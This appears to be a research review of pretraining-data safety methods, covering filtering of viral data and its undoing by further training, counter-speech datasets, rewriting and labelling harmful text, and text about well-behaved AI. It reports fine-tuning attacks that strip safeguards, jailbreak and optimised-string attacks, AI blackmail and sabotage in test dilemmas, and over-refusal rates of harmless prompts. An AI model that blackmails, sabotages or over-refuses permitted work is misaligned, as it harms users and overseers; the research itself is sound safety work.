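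A more substantial difference is how easily an attacker can get the removed data. Protein sequences are in public databases, already sorted by virus, so Maiwald and colleagues could reasonably leave out the cost of finding them. O'Brien and colleagues argue that finding the data could be the main obstacle for someone attacking a language model. WMDP's datasets and test questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and a collection of dangerous text could be harder to assemble than this harmless substitute. However, that sum includes the cost of writing the test questions, and the documents removed by a filter for web text were on the public web. It is unknown how good the attacker's collection has to be.

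An attacker may not need the exact data that the developer removed. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) studied Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. Less than an hour of training on related species, using a single H100, lowered the model's perplexity on a held-out species to the level of harmless DNA it had seen in pretraining. Training on more distantly related groups helped much less, and in one case 2,000 steps produced no significant improvement. A filter therefore has to cover related material as well, which is easier to define for viruses than for ideas in text.

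Wei and colleagues also applied linear probes to Evo 2's internal representations and could predict some properties of viruses about as well as with a model trained on unfiltered data. Evidently, the probes could still recover some of the information the developers meant to exclude. However, no unfiltered version of Evo 2 exists for comparison, so the experiment cannot show how much the filter removed.

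The choice of test also matters. A protein model has one task, and practice on any protein helps with it. When Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest filtered model only on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its gap with the original unfiltered model on viral mutations. An unfiltered model given the same training stayed well ahead. O'Brien and colleagues saw no such recovery with Wikipedia text, but Wikipedia is much less similar to their exam than one protein is to another. Further training on permitted biology papers would have been a closer comparison.

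### What this means for openly released models

Filtering the training data protects an open-weight model against people who download it and only ask it questions, and against accidental loss of the safeguard. Guardrail models and refusal training are much easier to remove. Filtering only delays someone who has the data and knows how to train a model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes filtering in biological models in similar terms, and warns that language models can now help people remove such safeguards. Filtering relies partly on attackers lacking the skill to train the model further, and that skill is becoming less scarce.

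Filtering may be more expensive to undo in larger models. Between the two largest protein models, the cost of recovery rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If that trend continued, a model with 300 billion parameters would cost between $5,000 and $8,000 to restore. This estimate is little better than a guess because it extends the trend a hundredfold, but it suggests that computing costs alone would stop hobbyists and not an organised group.

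Before the protein study, expert opinion had been growing more optimistic about filtering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from August, said that work on pretraining data can build strong safeguards into AI systems, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentioned emerging evidence that models can robustly lack scientific knowledge. This optimism is still justified for a model that stays on its developer's servers, where outsiders can't retrain it freely. For released models, whether it is justified now depends heavily on how hard the removed data is to obtain.

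Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to restrict access to the models or to the most sensitive data. One of their results suggests that restricting a fairly small set of data could work, as long as nobody has already published it. When they removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the 650-million-parameter model did not learn about those families from the ones that remained. Published data is very hard to withdraw, and so are a model's parameters once people have downloaded them.

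### Who filters for dangerous knowledge

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 overview, lists pretraining filters as one of five current kinds of safeguard against extreme misuse. O'Brien and colleagues name Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as developers that have publicly mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content. As of their 2025 study, none of the four had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. Chen and colleagues' study is more informative, but it describes experimental models, so it does not show what Anthropic removes from the training data of the Claude models it sells.

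Developers of biological models have been more specific. Besides Evo 2, Maiwald and colleagues name ESM3-open, a protein model whose developers removed a large set of viral proteins and reported a substantial loss of ability on viral mutations, with little loss elsewhere. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes used such filtering to justify releasing a model's parameters. Developers who make that argument should first try to restore the ability by training the model on the removed data, and publish the resources this took.

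## Writing counter-speech for a training corpus

Filtering removes harmful text from a training corpus, while counter-speech augmentation keeps a hateful claim and adds a reply next to it. Somebody has to produce those replies. Most existing collections are small, and their replies are short and were written to help charities answer abuse on social media rather than to train models.

Counter-speech has to be a direct response, according to the survey *Mining the online infosphere* (2021). Bonaldi (2025) likewise writes in *Machines Against Rage*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Trento, that it exists only in relation to the text it answers. A cheerful article about immigrant doctors may do some good in a corpus, but it isn't counter-speech, because it isn't presented to the model as an answer to anything.

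### Types of reply

Most researchers start from a list of counter-speech types that Susan Benesch and colleagues drew up in 2016. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the types with replies to the claim that immigrants are "invading and stealing our resources". The table paraphrases three of these replies.

| Type | Reply |
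|---|---|
| Facts | Studies find that migrants on the whole pay more into public finances than they take out. |
| Contradiction | That is an odd complaint from Britain, given how much its empire took from the colonies. |
| Empathy | I'm British too, and I know times are hard, but immigrants didn't cost you your job. |

Someone replying to a hateful post might warn its writer of the consequences, pointing out that spreading hate is illegal and that the police may call. They might also use humour, for example by asking how the Spanish feel about British holidaymakers. People also denounce the post or ask its writer for a source.

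A model could learn different things from different kinds of counter-speech. A factual reply contains information about the claim it answers, while a denunciation would fit under almost any hateful post. A warning that a post is illegal may be untrue, since the same post can be a crime in one country and legal in another.

Advice on persuading people doesn't necessarily apply to a training corpus. *CrowdCounter* (Saha, Datta and colleagues, 2024) leaves factual replies out of its dataset because guidance on counter-speech does not recommend them. In a training corpus, factual replies may well be the most useful type, because the model can reuse the facts when someone asks about the claim being countered.

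### Why a reply might do what deletion cannot

Even if developers delete every post claiming that immigrants are thieves, a user can still type the claim into a prompt. The model then has to continue from whatever else it has learned. If the corpus instead contains the claim followed by a rebuttal, training makes the model more likely to rebut the claim when it appears in a prompt. The corpus also keeps examples of abuse, which the model needs to recognise abuse.

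The drawback is that ordinary training applies to the whole pair, meaning the claim and its reply:

log p(claim, reply) = log p(claim) + log p(reply | claim)

Training increases both terms on the right, so it also trains the model to write the claim. Masking the loss on the claim would remove the first term and keep the second. Only experiments can show whether either version changes what a finished model writes.

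Adding counter-speech also depends on the detector. If a detector wrongly marks "I'm a gay man" as hateful and a program writes a rebuttal, the pair would teach the model to argue with gay people about who they are, which is arguably worse than filtering the sentence out.

### Experts and crowd workers

Experts write the best replies. In one example from Bonaldi's thesis, a hateful post claims that Jews control the banks and Hollywood. The expert's reply teaches a reader or a model where the claim came from, tracing it to *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery about a Jewish conspiracy, and comparing it with older accusations such as spreading the plague.

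Expert-written counter-speech is slow and expensive to produce. CONAN, a dataset built with staff of non-governmental organisations (NGOs), has 14,988 pairs of hate speech and counter-speech in English, French and Italian, but they all concern hatred of Muslims. Another expert dataset in Bonaldi's survey has only 195 pairs.

Crowd workers are cheaper and tend to write simpler replies. One worker, told to answer a post full of slurs, wrote only that the poster should stop using racism and medical conditions as insults.

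Saha and colleagues tried to prevent this through the design of the task. They selected 1,325 abusive posts from the social network Gab, excluding posts that contained little besides slurs because a stock denunciation would answer those. They asked up to three people to reply to each post, each using a different assigned type of reply: warning, shaming, empathy, humour, contradiction or questions. The software rejected replies that had five words or fewer, contained grammatical errors, or were nearly identical to one already submitted more than ten times.

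Forty-four workers wrote more than 3,400 replies. The replies average 21 words, compared with about 16 in two older crowd-written datasets, and vary more in meaning. They are still very short. The automatic checks can catch repeated replies but not foolish ones, and an expert checked only three samples from each batch of 50 posts.

### Model drafts edited by people

Bonaldi and colleagues at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler tried to balance quality and cost. Their dataset, Multi-Target CONAN, has 5,003 English pairs of hate speech and counter-speech about groups including Jews, migrants, women and disabled people.

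The researchers first trained GPT-2 on 880 pairs from 20 NGO experts, each consisting of a hateful statement and a reply. GPT-2 then wrote new pairs. Three trained reviewers accepted, edited or discarded each one and checked any facts. The researchers added the approved pairs to the training data, retrained GPT-2 and repeated the process.

Over the first rounds, the reviewers had to edit less and less. But the pairs also became more repetitive, and some target groups came to dominate while others disappeared. Giving the model new material, such as arguments from a debating site, restored some of the variety and balance, but the reviewers then had to edit more.

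The reviewers' corrections show why human review was needed. One reviewer replaced a draft's claim that hate crimes had fallen since 2014 with a statement that those against queer people had almost doubled. Another model, trained only on the debating site, answered a call to kill all Jews by suggesting that they convert to another religion instead. This reply argues against the killing but accepts the premise that Jews should disappear.

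Drafts that reviewers accepted unchanged averaged 31 tokens, compared with 37 for those they edited, and were often stock phrases such as "You cannot say this about an entire religion". The hateful statements are also artificial, and the researchers kept them simple and stereotyped to limit misuse. A model trained on them might therefore not learn to answer the coded or indirect hate that real forums contain.

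### Replies from real threads

Real discussions offer more natural language, but counter-speech is hard to find in them. It makes up under 1% of the posts in two collections covered by Bonaldi's survey, with 116 examples in 20,000 labelled tweets and 220 in 27,494 Reddit comments.

Many replies to hate speech are also hostile. In *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026) studied hateful communities on Reddit. The Perspective toxicity classifier scored counter-speech there as less toxic than hate speech but 88% more toxic than the communities' other posts. Perspective tends to wrongly flag counter-speech as toxic, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, a developer who copied these replies into a corpus unchecked would be adding insults to it.

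Collecting replies can endanger the people who wrote them. NGO staff often work under assumed identities, and Bonaldi warns that anyone could search for the published text and find their accounts. Paraphrasing the replies would make the accounts harder to find.

### Vague replies from language models

Models can write replies without human help, but the most common fault in those replies is vagueness. Tekiroğlu, Bonaldi and colleagues trained five models on the 5,003 pairs in *Using Pre-Trained Language Models for Producing Counter Narratives Against Hate Speech* (2022). Annotators noticed that the models used stock lines such as "they are our brothers and sisters" regardless of which group the post had attacked.

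Part of the cause was the method used to select words. Searching for the most probable reply produced the replies that annotators rated most suitable but least specific, at 2.5 out of 5 for specificity. Random sampling gave more specific and varied replies. These models are old, but the trade-off matters when generating millions of replies, because repeating the same safe answer adds very little to the corpus.

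Bonaldi also tested whether safety measures weaken the arguments. She had the model Mistral 7B answer posts from a white-supremacist forum, with and without an opening instruction to be respectful, avoid harmful content and promote positivity. Seventeen volunteers rated the replies from 1 to 5.

| Quality | With safety instruction | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the post | 3.62 | 3.86 |
| Suitable, polite style | 4.59 | 4.59 |
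| Facts provided | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Strength of argument | 3.04 | 3.38 |

Only the difference in strength of argument was statistically significant. The instruction made the arguments weaker without making the replies noticeably more polite. In one case, the reply generated with the instruction called a post about Black people harmful and urged a more just society, while the reply generated without it disputed the post's idea of civilisation.

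The experiment tested a written instruction, though it is sometimes taken as evidence about safety training. Bonaldi chose this version of Mistral because it had no known safety training. Models trained to be cautious may have the same weakness. A developer can check by comparing a few hundred replies from different models before generating a large set.

More specific requests may improve the replies. Replies scored significantly higher for relevance when Bonaldi told the model to address the hateful part of the post (3.98) than when she gave it no focus (3.50). Replies to the underlying stereotype, such as "immigrants are inferior to whites", had the highest average score for strength of argument, but the lead was small and they repeated one another more.

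Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, cite evidence that people and classifiers can tell model-written counter-speech from human writing, partly by its politeness and level of detail. *ParsCN* (2026) found that model-written replies in Persian were generally more predictable than human ones. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey, notes that models struggle with humour and rhetorical replies. A corpus built from one model's output would probably pass on these traits.

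### Invented facts, missing groups and imitation dialect

An invented statistic does more damage in a corpus than in a single reply, because the model may repeat it to many users. *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* (2025) describes a system that retrieves relevant information before writing a reply. A reviewer can then check the reply against that information. True figures also go out of date, as in Bonaldi's example of answering a claim about this year's immigration with numbers from 2017. A reply meant for training should therefore give the year of any statistic.

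Counter-speech data covers the targets of hate speech very unevenly. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) used 1,400 human-written replies from an existing benchmark. A third of them (463) answered hatred of Muslims, while nine groups, including refugees and disabled people, had fewer than 25 replies each.

Models cannot always fill such gaps by analogy. When Tekiroğlu and colleagues left one group out of the training data, the quality of the replies about it depended on whether a similar group remained. Examples about Jews, for instance, improved replies about Muslims, as both are religious groups. A group with no close counterpart in the data is likely to get the weakest replies, so it needs its own examples.

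Developers may also want replies in African American English (AAE), but models imitate it badly. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) compared text from three models with interviews of native speakers. Gemma 2 used "ain't" three times as often as the speakers did, while GPT-4o-mini hardly used it. Llama 3 used the habitual "be", as in "he be driving", 14% as often as the speakers did.

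The models' invented life stories also repeatedly featured poverty, gangs and absent fathers. *Vernacular?* (2024) found stereotyped spellings such as "dey" and "fo sho". Web corpora already contain a lot of imitation AAE, and synthetic replies like these would add more.

If the hateful posts include African American English (AAE) and every reply is in White-aligned English, the model may learn to associate AAE with hate. The safest course is to have AAE speakers write or edit some of the replies, and to check that AAE is about as common in the replies as in the posts.

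### The problem of scale

CrowdCounter and Multi-Target CONAN together contain about 8,400 pairs. At a generous 100 tokens per pair, that is:

8,400 × 100 = 0.84 million tokens

In a corpus of a trillion tokens, this is less than one part in a million. Adding the roughly 56,000 pairs in the two older crowd-written datasets would bring the total to only 6.4 million tokens.

Tice and colleagues changed their models' behaviour by adding documents that made up about 1% of the training text. Nobody knows whether counter-speech needs the same share, but 1% is a reasonable figure for planning. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, that is 10 billion tokens, or 100 million pairs of 100 tokens each. Reaching that number with only 8,400 pairs would mean repeating each one about 12,000 times, and the model would probably memorise them instead of learning to answer new claims.

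People cannot write or edit 100 million pairs. The three reviewers of Multi-Target CONAN worked for 18 weeks and added about 4,100 pairs to the experts' 880. Each reviewer averaged about 76 pairs per week, and at that rate one person would take about 25,000 years to produce 100 million.

Synthetic text is the only realistic way to reach 1%. At $1.25 per million tokens generated, the price used in the earlier filtering example, 10 billion tokens would cost $12,500. Instructions and checking would add to this, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of training a large model.

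Variety is harder to achieve. A corpus of 100 million pairs based on CrowdCounter's 1,325 posts would need about 75,000 replies to each post. Tice and colleagues faced a similar problem and used six models to write nearly 15 million documents about AI, in forms ranging from news articles and lecture transcripts to science fiction. Counter-speech could take equally varied forms. A textbook chapter that quotes a racist claim and explains where it came from has room for evidence that would not fit in a 21-word reply.

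The developer can also reduce the amount of counter-speech needed by adding it only late in training. Tice and colleagues obtained most of the benefit by adding their documents in just the last tenth. For a trillion-token corpus, 1% of that final stage is a billion tokens, or 10 million pairs. The small human-written datasets remain useful as examples for the generator and as a standard for judging its output.

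### Effects on human readers

Studies of human readers have had mixed results. Hickey and colleagues formed 16,513 matched groups of three Reddit users who had just posted hate speech in a hateful community for the first time. In each group, one user received counter-speech, one received another kind of reply, and one received no reply. Those who received counter-speech were less likely to keep posting there. Hostile counter-speech seemed no better or worse at this, but it drew more hostility within the same discussion. The researchers did not assign the replies at random, so other differences between the users could explain part of the result.

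Chung and colleagues review research in which empathetic replies reduced hate speech slightly in one experiment, while correcting false information left people more willing to justify violence in another. Cima and colleagues cite a field experiment in which replies that a model tailored to each post increased toxicity, while generic warnings reduced hateful posting.

These findings do not show how counter-speech affects a language model. People may respond to who is speaking or resent being corrected in public, whereas training changes the probabilities a model gives to words. A reply could therefore be good training text even if it fails to persuade a bigot, and might teach a model nothing if it works on people because a friend wrote it.

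### Checking the replies

Even human-written replies are often poor. In the benchmark that Alali and colleagues used, experts gave half of the human-written replies the lowest of three scores for being usable without editing, and 95% scored 1 or 2 out of 5 for specific and coherent argument.

Language models are poor substitutes for these experts. Alali and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models, and the best agreement with the experts' scores was a kappa of 0.19. Agreement rose to 0.35 when the researchers used a model's scores only to decide which of two replies to the same post was better, so models may be more useful for ranking replies than for grading them. Two of the models agreed closely with each other (0.76) but not with the experts, so agreement among model judges is not proof of quality. The researchers did not test closed models, which may do better.

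In practice, a developer can have a model discard the weaker replies and have people read a random sample of the rest. If they read 400 pairs and find false statements in 20, the error rate is about 5%, give or take two percentage points. In a set of 100 million pairs, roughly 5 million would contain false statements, and the developer should fix the generator before training on any of the set.

Reviewers can use this checklist:

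- **The original is harmful.** Apply the written labelling guide, and discard any pair that answers a harmless text.
- **The reply fits this claim.** Imagine it under a post about a different group. If it would work just as well there, it is too vague.
- **It gives a reason.** A denunciation or a call for kindness is not enough by itself.
- **It rejects the premise.** Watch for replies that dispute a detail and accept the prejudice behind it.
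- **Its facts are true and dated.** Keep a record of the source for each one.
- **It is not hostile.** It should criticise the claim without insulting the writer or another group.
- **The set is varied.** Remove near-duplicates, count stock phrases, and include longer documents as well as short replies.
- **Every target group has good replies.** Sample and score each group separately, with reviewers from that group where possible.
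- **The dialect is real.** Have native speakers check it, and make sure it does not appear mainly on the hateful side.
- **Nobody is identifiable.** Remove names, and paraphrase replies taken from real accounts.
- **The pairs survive the pipeline.** Add them after the toxicity filter has run, and confirm that no later step separates a claim from its reply.

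## Training on counter-speech, rewritten text and labelled text: what the experiments show

No one appears to have published the most direct test of counter-speech augmentation, which would add hateful statements and replies to a pretraining corpus and compare the resulting model with one trained without the replies. The evidence comes from related methods, in which researchers have inserted comments into harmful pages, rewritten such pages as lessons, labelled harmful sentences, or added stories about well-behaved AI systems. Several of these methods made models safer, but most of the tests measured something other than hate speech.

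The closest experiment with real counter-speech took place after pretraining. *Let the Models Respond* (2023) tested two chat models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, after further training on dialogues in which people answer hateful statements. Perspective then scored the models' continuations of the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. The training adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The experiment can show whether replies change the tone of an existing chatbot, but not what a model would learn from replies included throughout pretraining.

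### Comments inserted into harmful pages

The method in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* is the nearest thing to counter-speech in pretraining itself. The researchers selected every document that their classifier rated harmful and an equal amount of harmless text. They gave a language model each document up to a random point, along with a constitution (a written statement of the values an assistant should hold). The model wrote a short first-person comment on what it had read, and the researchers inserted the comment at that point, after a special token that marked the assistant's voice. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added 2.7 billion tokens (0.55%) to a corpus of 500 billion.

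The researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters on this corpus. The comments appeared throughout pretraining for some models, only in its final stage for others, and in both for a third group. For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary model and a "filtered" one that learned nothing from the harmful documents. All the models then received the same post-training.

The model trained with comments from the start followed the constitution more closely. In dilemmas where an AI must choose between a safe and a risky action, it took the risky one 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. The model trained with comments only at the end showed no such improvement on the dilemmas. But every model trained with comments, including this one, was better than both the ordinary and the filtered model at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's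 safeguards.

In smaller trials, the researchers changed one feature of the method at a time. Commenting only on harmful documents worked less well than commenting on both harmful and ordinary ones, so a model may also need examples of ordinary responses to ordinary text. Third-person comments barely improved how well the model learned the constitution. First-person comments also barely helped when the researchers removed the training loss on the harmful documents. This casts some doubt on masking a hateful claim and training only on the reply, although the model trained this way resisted jailbreaks slightly better than the ordinary model.

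These comments judge a text against a list of values, whereas good counter-speech disputes a claim with evidence. They also differ from counter-speech in covering every kind of harm the classifier recognises. The main tests did not measure how often the models wrote abuse unprompted. The improvement on the dilemmas depended on post-training with dialogues written in the same style as the comments, so a developer who adds replies to a corpus and then uses standard post-training might see much less benefit.

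### Rewriting harmful pages as lessons

*Safety Pretraining* describes the fullest attempt to turn harmful text into useful training data. The researchers scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), using the two combined classifiers described earlier, and then treated each page according to its score.

For pages with scores of 1 to 3, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrote the text in one of several formats, such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a conversation between friends. Its instructions were to keep the ideas, explain why any sensitive ones were sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read on its own. This produced about 100 billion tokens.

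The researchers turned pages with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and explains why. They call this collection RefuseWeb. They also had Llama turn the dialogues into articles that teach the same moral lesson.

Finally, they tagged harmful text by inserting a special token at about 5% of its positions. The tags work with a text-generation method called SafeBeam. At each step, SafeBeam holds several candidate continuations and calculates how likely the tag is to follow each one. It discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag, then keeps the most likely continuations from the rest.

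The researchers tested these measures on models with 1.7 billion parameters. After post-training, which included examples of refusals, every model refused nearly all harmful requests. The researchers then trained the models on harmless mathematics problems, which can weaken such safeguards. The table shows the attack success rate after this step, which is the share of harmful requests the model complied with. Each row from the third onwards adds one measure to the row above. The last two columns give, where reported, the average score on nine tests of general ability and the score on one of them, the TriviaQA quiz.

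| Training text | Attack success rate | General ability | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All web pages, unaltered | 38.8% | 42.8% | 35.2% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% | 33.0% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | | |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% | 33.3% |
| Plus tags | about 8% | | |

Strict filtering by itself made the model slightly easier to misuse. The researchers say this is because a model trained without unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. However, this filter was far stricter than a normal toxicity filter, since a page could score 1 for mild profanity or a mention of alcohol.

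The added text helped at every step, with little loss of average ability. It is harder to tell which kind helped most, because the researchers added them in a fixed order, so the later models also had all the earlier additions. The refusal dialogues also closely resemble the test, in which the right answer to a harmful request is a refusal, so some of their benefit may come from practice at that format. The moral lessons are more interesting for counter-speech because they are articles rather than dialogues, and they still lowered the rate by about five points.

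Tags were much less effective when the researchers introduced them only in post-training. After the mathematics training, the attack success rate was about 30%, compared with about 8% when the tags were introduced in pretraining.

The protection survives further training on harmless data but not a deliberate attack. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained the finished model, SafeLM, on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. It then complied with more than 75% of the harmful requests in their test, and with more than 60% even when they used SafeBeam. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' earlier finding that such models were not consistently harder to retrain for harm.

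### When to introduce the altered text

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, several of the same researchers then varied when training on altered text began. They used the same kinds of altered text and trained each model on 600 billion tokens. One model received the altered text from the beginning, others trained only on safe pages for the first 20% or 60% of the tokens, and one never received it.

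With ordinary generation, the middle starting points were safest before post-training. After post-training and the round of harmless mathematics, a start at about 20% was best, while SafeBeam worked best with tags from the beginning. The researchers also attacked the models by adding automatically optimised strings of text to harmful requests. With SafeBeam, models with a delayed start resisted these attacks much better than those with tags from the beginning, but the starting point made no noticeable difference with ordinary generation.

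A later start also means less altered text. For the model that began at 60%, altered text could appear only in the last 40% of training, so timing and quantity changed together. The researchers point out that more altered text did not always make a model safer, which suggests that quantity cannot explain the whole result, but the experiment still can't separate the two effects. A cleaner version would give every model the same number of altered documents and change only when they appear in training.

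Models scored 12.7% on TriviaQA when training included rewritten text from the start, 10.0% when it was added from the 20% mark, 5.8% when it was added from the 60% mark, and 6.0% with safe pages only. Rewriting therefore seems to preserve facts that filtering loses. In the earlier table, however, the TriviaQA score fell slightly after the researchers added rewritten pages. The scores there are also much higher, at 33% to 35%, so the two teams probably ran the quiz differently. Because the results conflict, a developer who chooses rewriting to preserve knowledge should check that it does.

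### Labelling sentences instead of deleting them

The tags in these experiments build on *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023). Korbak and colleagues scored every sentence in 3.32 billion tokens of the Pile with the toxicity classifier Detoxify, and put a "good" or "bad" label before each sentence depending on its score. When they used the finished model, they put the "good" label at the start of its input.

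An ordinary model learns a mixture of both kinds of text:

p(text) = p(good) × p(text | good) + p(bad) × p(text | bad)

A model trained on labelled text can learn the two conditional probabilities separately, and the developer then asks for the first.

In models with 124 million parameters, labelling reduced the average toxicity score of unprompted text from 0.0141 to 0.0011, a lower score than filtering or three other methods achieved. It also slightly improved accuracy on LAMBADA, the test of predicting a passage's last word, while filtering reduced it. Detoxify supplied both the labels and the final scores, so its errors could make labelling look more effective than it is.

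In 2020, Gehman and colleagues labelled whole documents in a short extra round of training and saw little benefit. Korbak and colleagues instead labelled sentences and used the labels throughout training, and both changes seem to matter. Labelling sentences worked substantially better than labelling documents. Models trained with labels for only the last half or last tenth of the tokens ended up more toxic than the model trained with labels throughout.

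It was also harder to get offensive replies from the labelled model. The researchers had another language model write prompts intended to draw out such replies, and improve the prompts over ten rounds. The labelled model's replies remained up to ten times less toxic than the ordinary model's. However, they became more toxic with each round, with no sign of levelling off, so a persistent user could probably get worse replies with more rounds.

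Labelling does not solve detector bias. If a detector often marks harmless African American English as toxic, those sentences stay in the corpus but are labelled "bad". The model may then learn to avoid the dialect whenever a developer asks for "good" text. It would still be able to read the dialect, so labelling is better than removing the sentences. But labelled data needs the same audit by dialect and identity.

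Instead of labelling text in advance, Li and colleagues placed a verdict after each passage, making it more like a reply. They split educational web pages into passages of up to about 100 words and used a small guardrail model to mark each one safe or unsafe. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on this text, then taught it in post-training to judge its own answers in the same way while writing them. It recognised 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for a model trained on verdicts only in post-training. Its precision was slightly lower, at 95% compared with 98%.

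The same team built a small artificial world to test whether safe training text is enough to prevent harmful answers. Their model learned facts such as "drug B leads to heart failure", which a patient might need to know. The dangerous version reversed the fact, telling someone who wants to cause heart failure which drug to use. After the researchers removed every reversed statement, a simple attack still got harmful answers 31% of the time, because the model could infer the reverse. The rate was 43% when they instead rewrote those statements with a warning, and 8% when they added verdicts to the filtered text. Removing all mention of dangerous effects also reduced harmful answers, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%.

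Rewriting is a poor choice for dangerous knowledge, because a warning about a poison can still name the poison. This is less of a problem for hate speech. A rebuttal of a racist claim also repeats the claim, but people can easily find such claims without a language model.

Verdicts protect only systems that the developer controls. In the main test, the developer could mix a few safety examples into any further training and adjust the format of prompts. Without those precautions, training on harmful examples raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 7% to 79.5%.

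### Text about how AI systems behave

Other experiments add text about AI itself. The strongest pretraining result, described at the start, comes from Tice and colleagues, who added artificial documents about well-behaved AIs. They used 5 billion tokens of these documents in the main part of pretraining and 500 million in the final stage.

The developer may need far fewer of these documents. After post-training, the model with documents throughout chose the harmful action 13.2% of the time. Another model, trained on only 500 million tokens of these documents in a short extra stage after pretraining, chose it 15.2% of the time. Adding the documents lowered average scores on seven ability tests by two to four percentage points. Some scores fell further. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the model with documents throughout scored 55%, while the ordinary model scored 66%.

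Many of the documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action, explains why it is tempting and then rejects it. This structure resembles a hateful claim followed by a rebuttal, and training on these documents worked much better than removing text about the subject. But both the documents and the questions were about how AI assistants behave. A reply to a bigot on a forum doesn't describe how an assistant should behave, so the model might treat it as just another example of what people write online.

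In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) provide evidence about what such text should contain. They gave pretrained Claude models further training, then tested them on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They did not study pretraining or hate speech.

The first attempt used about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do wrong in similar dilemmas, and misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. New examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3%. A set of conversations in which Claude advises people on their own ethical problems achieved the same rate with a tenth as much text, even though it looked quite unlike the test. In the last step of preparing these conversations, Claude revised each response against its constitution. Without that step, the rate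 was 19%.

The team also trained models on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about admirable AIs. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The experiments suggest that replies that give reasons may be better training text than replies that only denounce, but this is still untested for hate speech.

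### The risk of repeating quoted harm

Training on counter-speech can also teach a model to write the hateful statements being answered, and the experiment with 4chan text showed that added abuse can make a model more abusive. Tice and colleagues saw a smaller effect when they added documents about badly behaved AIs. Harmful choices rose from 45% to 51% on questions that matched the documents and did not change on held-out questions.

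The replies can also be abusive. Hickey and colleagues checked whether counter-speech on hateful Reddit forums scored as toxic only because it quoted the original post or repeated its slurs. When they removed the quotations, replaced common slurs with neutral words and scored the replies again, the results barely changed. Cima and colleagues trained a model on online conversations to generate counter-speech, and measured the toxicity of those conversations because they had a similar worry.

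None of this rules out counter-speech. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, models trained on every harmful document in the corpus, with comments added, resisted jailbreaks better than the model trained on filtered data. The safest way to limit the risk is to attach replies to hateful pages already in the corpus, because inventing new claims to reply to would increase the amount of hate.

Masking the hateful text is the other precaution, but the evidence on it conflicts. Wang and colleagues found that a model could learn to recognise toxicity from masked text without producing much more toxic text itself. The trials with comments suggest that masking can weaken what the model learns from the response. The two teams measured different things, so a developer should try training both with and without masking.

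### Refusing harmless requests

A model trained on thousands of refusals may start to refuse harmless requests. *Safety Pretraining* tested for this with 300 requests that sound harmful but are not, and concluded that its method did not make the model less helpful. But *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used other tests of the same kind and found that SafeLM, the *Safety Pretraining* model, refused 33.2% of harmless prompts. The small trial models in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* refused between 13.6% and 17.2%.

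They then applied their own post-training to the version of SafeLM that had not yet been post-trained. Refusals of harmless prompts fell to 17.3%, so much of the over-refusal came from SafeLM's original post-training and not from the altered web pages. More attacks also succeeded, so part of the model's original safety evidently came from a general tendency to refuse.

Introducing the altered text early does not seem to make models refuse more ordinary requests. In the timing experiment, models trained on it from the beginning or from the 20% mark refused slightly fewer such requests than the others with standard generation.

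If most refusals in the training text concern attacks on minorities, a model may learn to refuse any question that mentions them, such as a request for the history of a mosque. An average refusal rate can hide this fault, so developers should measure refusals of harmless questions separately for each group.

### Preaching

The rewriting instructions in *Safety Pretraining* tell the model to address middle-school students, and one version describes them as having "malleable minds". In one example in the paper, the original page is a caption for a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. It says that two of the Black victims are still hanging and that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a parent tells a child that some people "did very hurtful things to others" and blames racism and a lack of respect for people who are different.

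The printed part of the conversation leaves out the town, the year and the trade in souvenirs, which are the facts that would teach a reader something about lynching. The researchers had rejected earlier instructions because the results were too sanitised, and chose this style because it kept more information.

The comments in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* carry a similar risk by design. The assistant learns to add first-person reflections to its answers and sometimes cites articles of its constitution. Some users would find this tiresome, and testing the assistant on harmful requests would not detect it.

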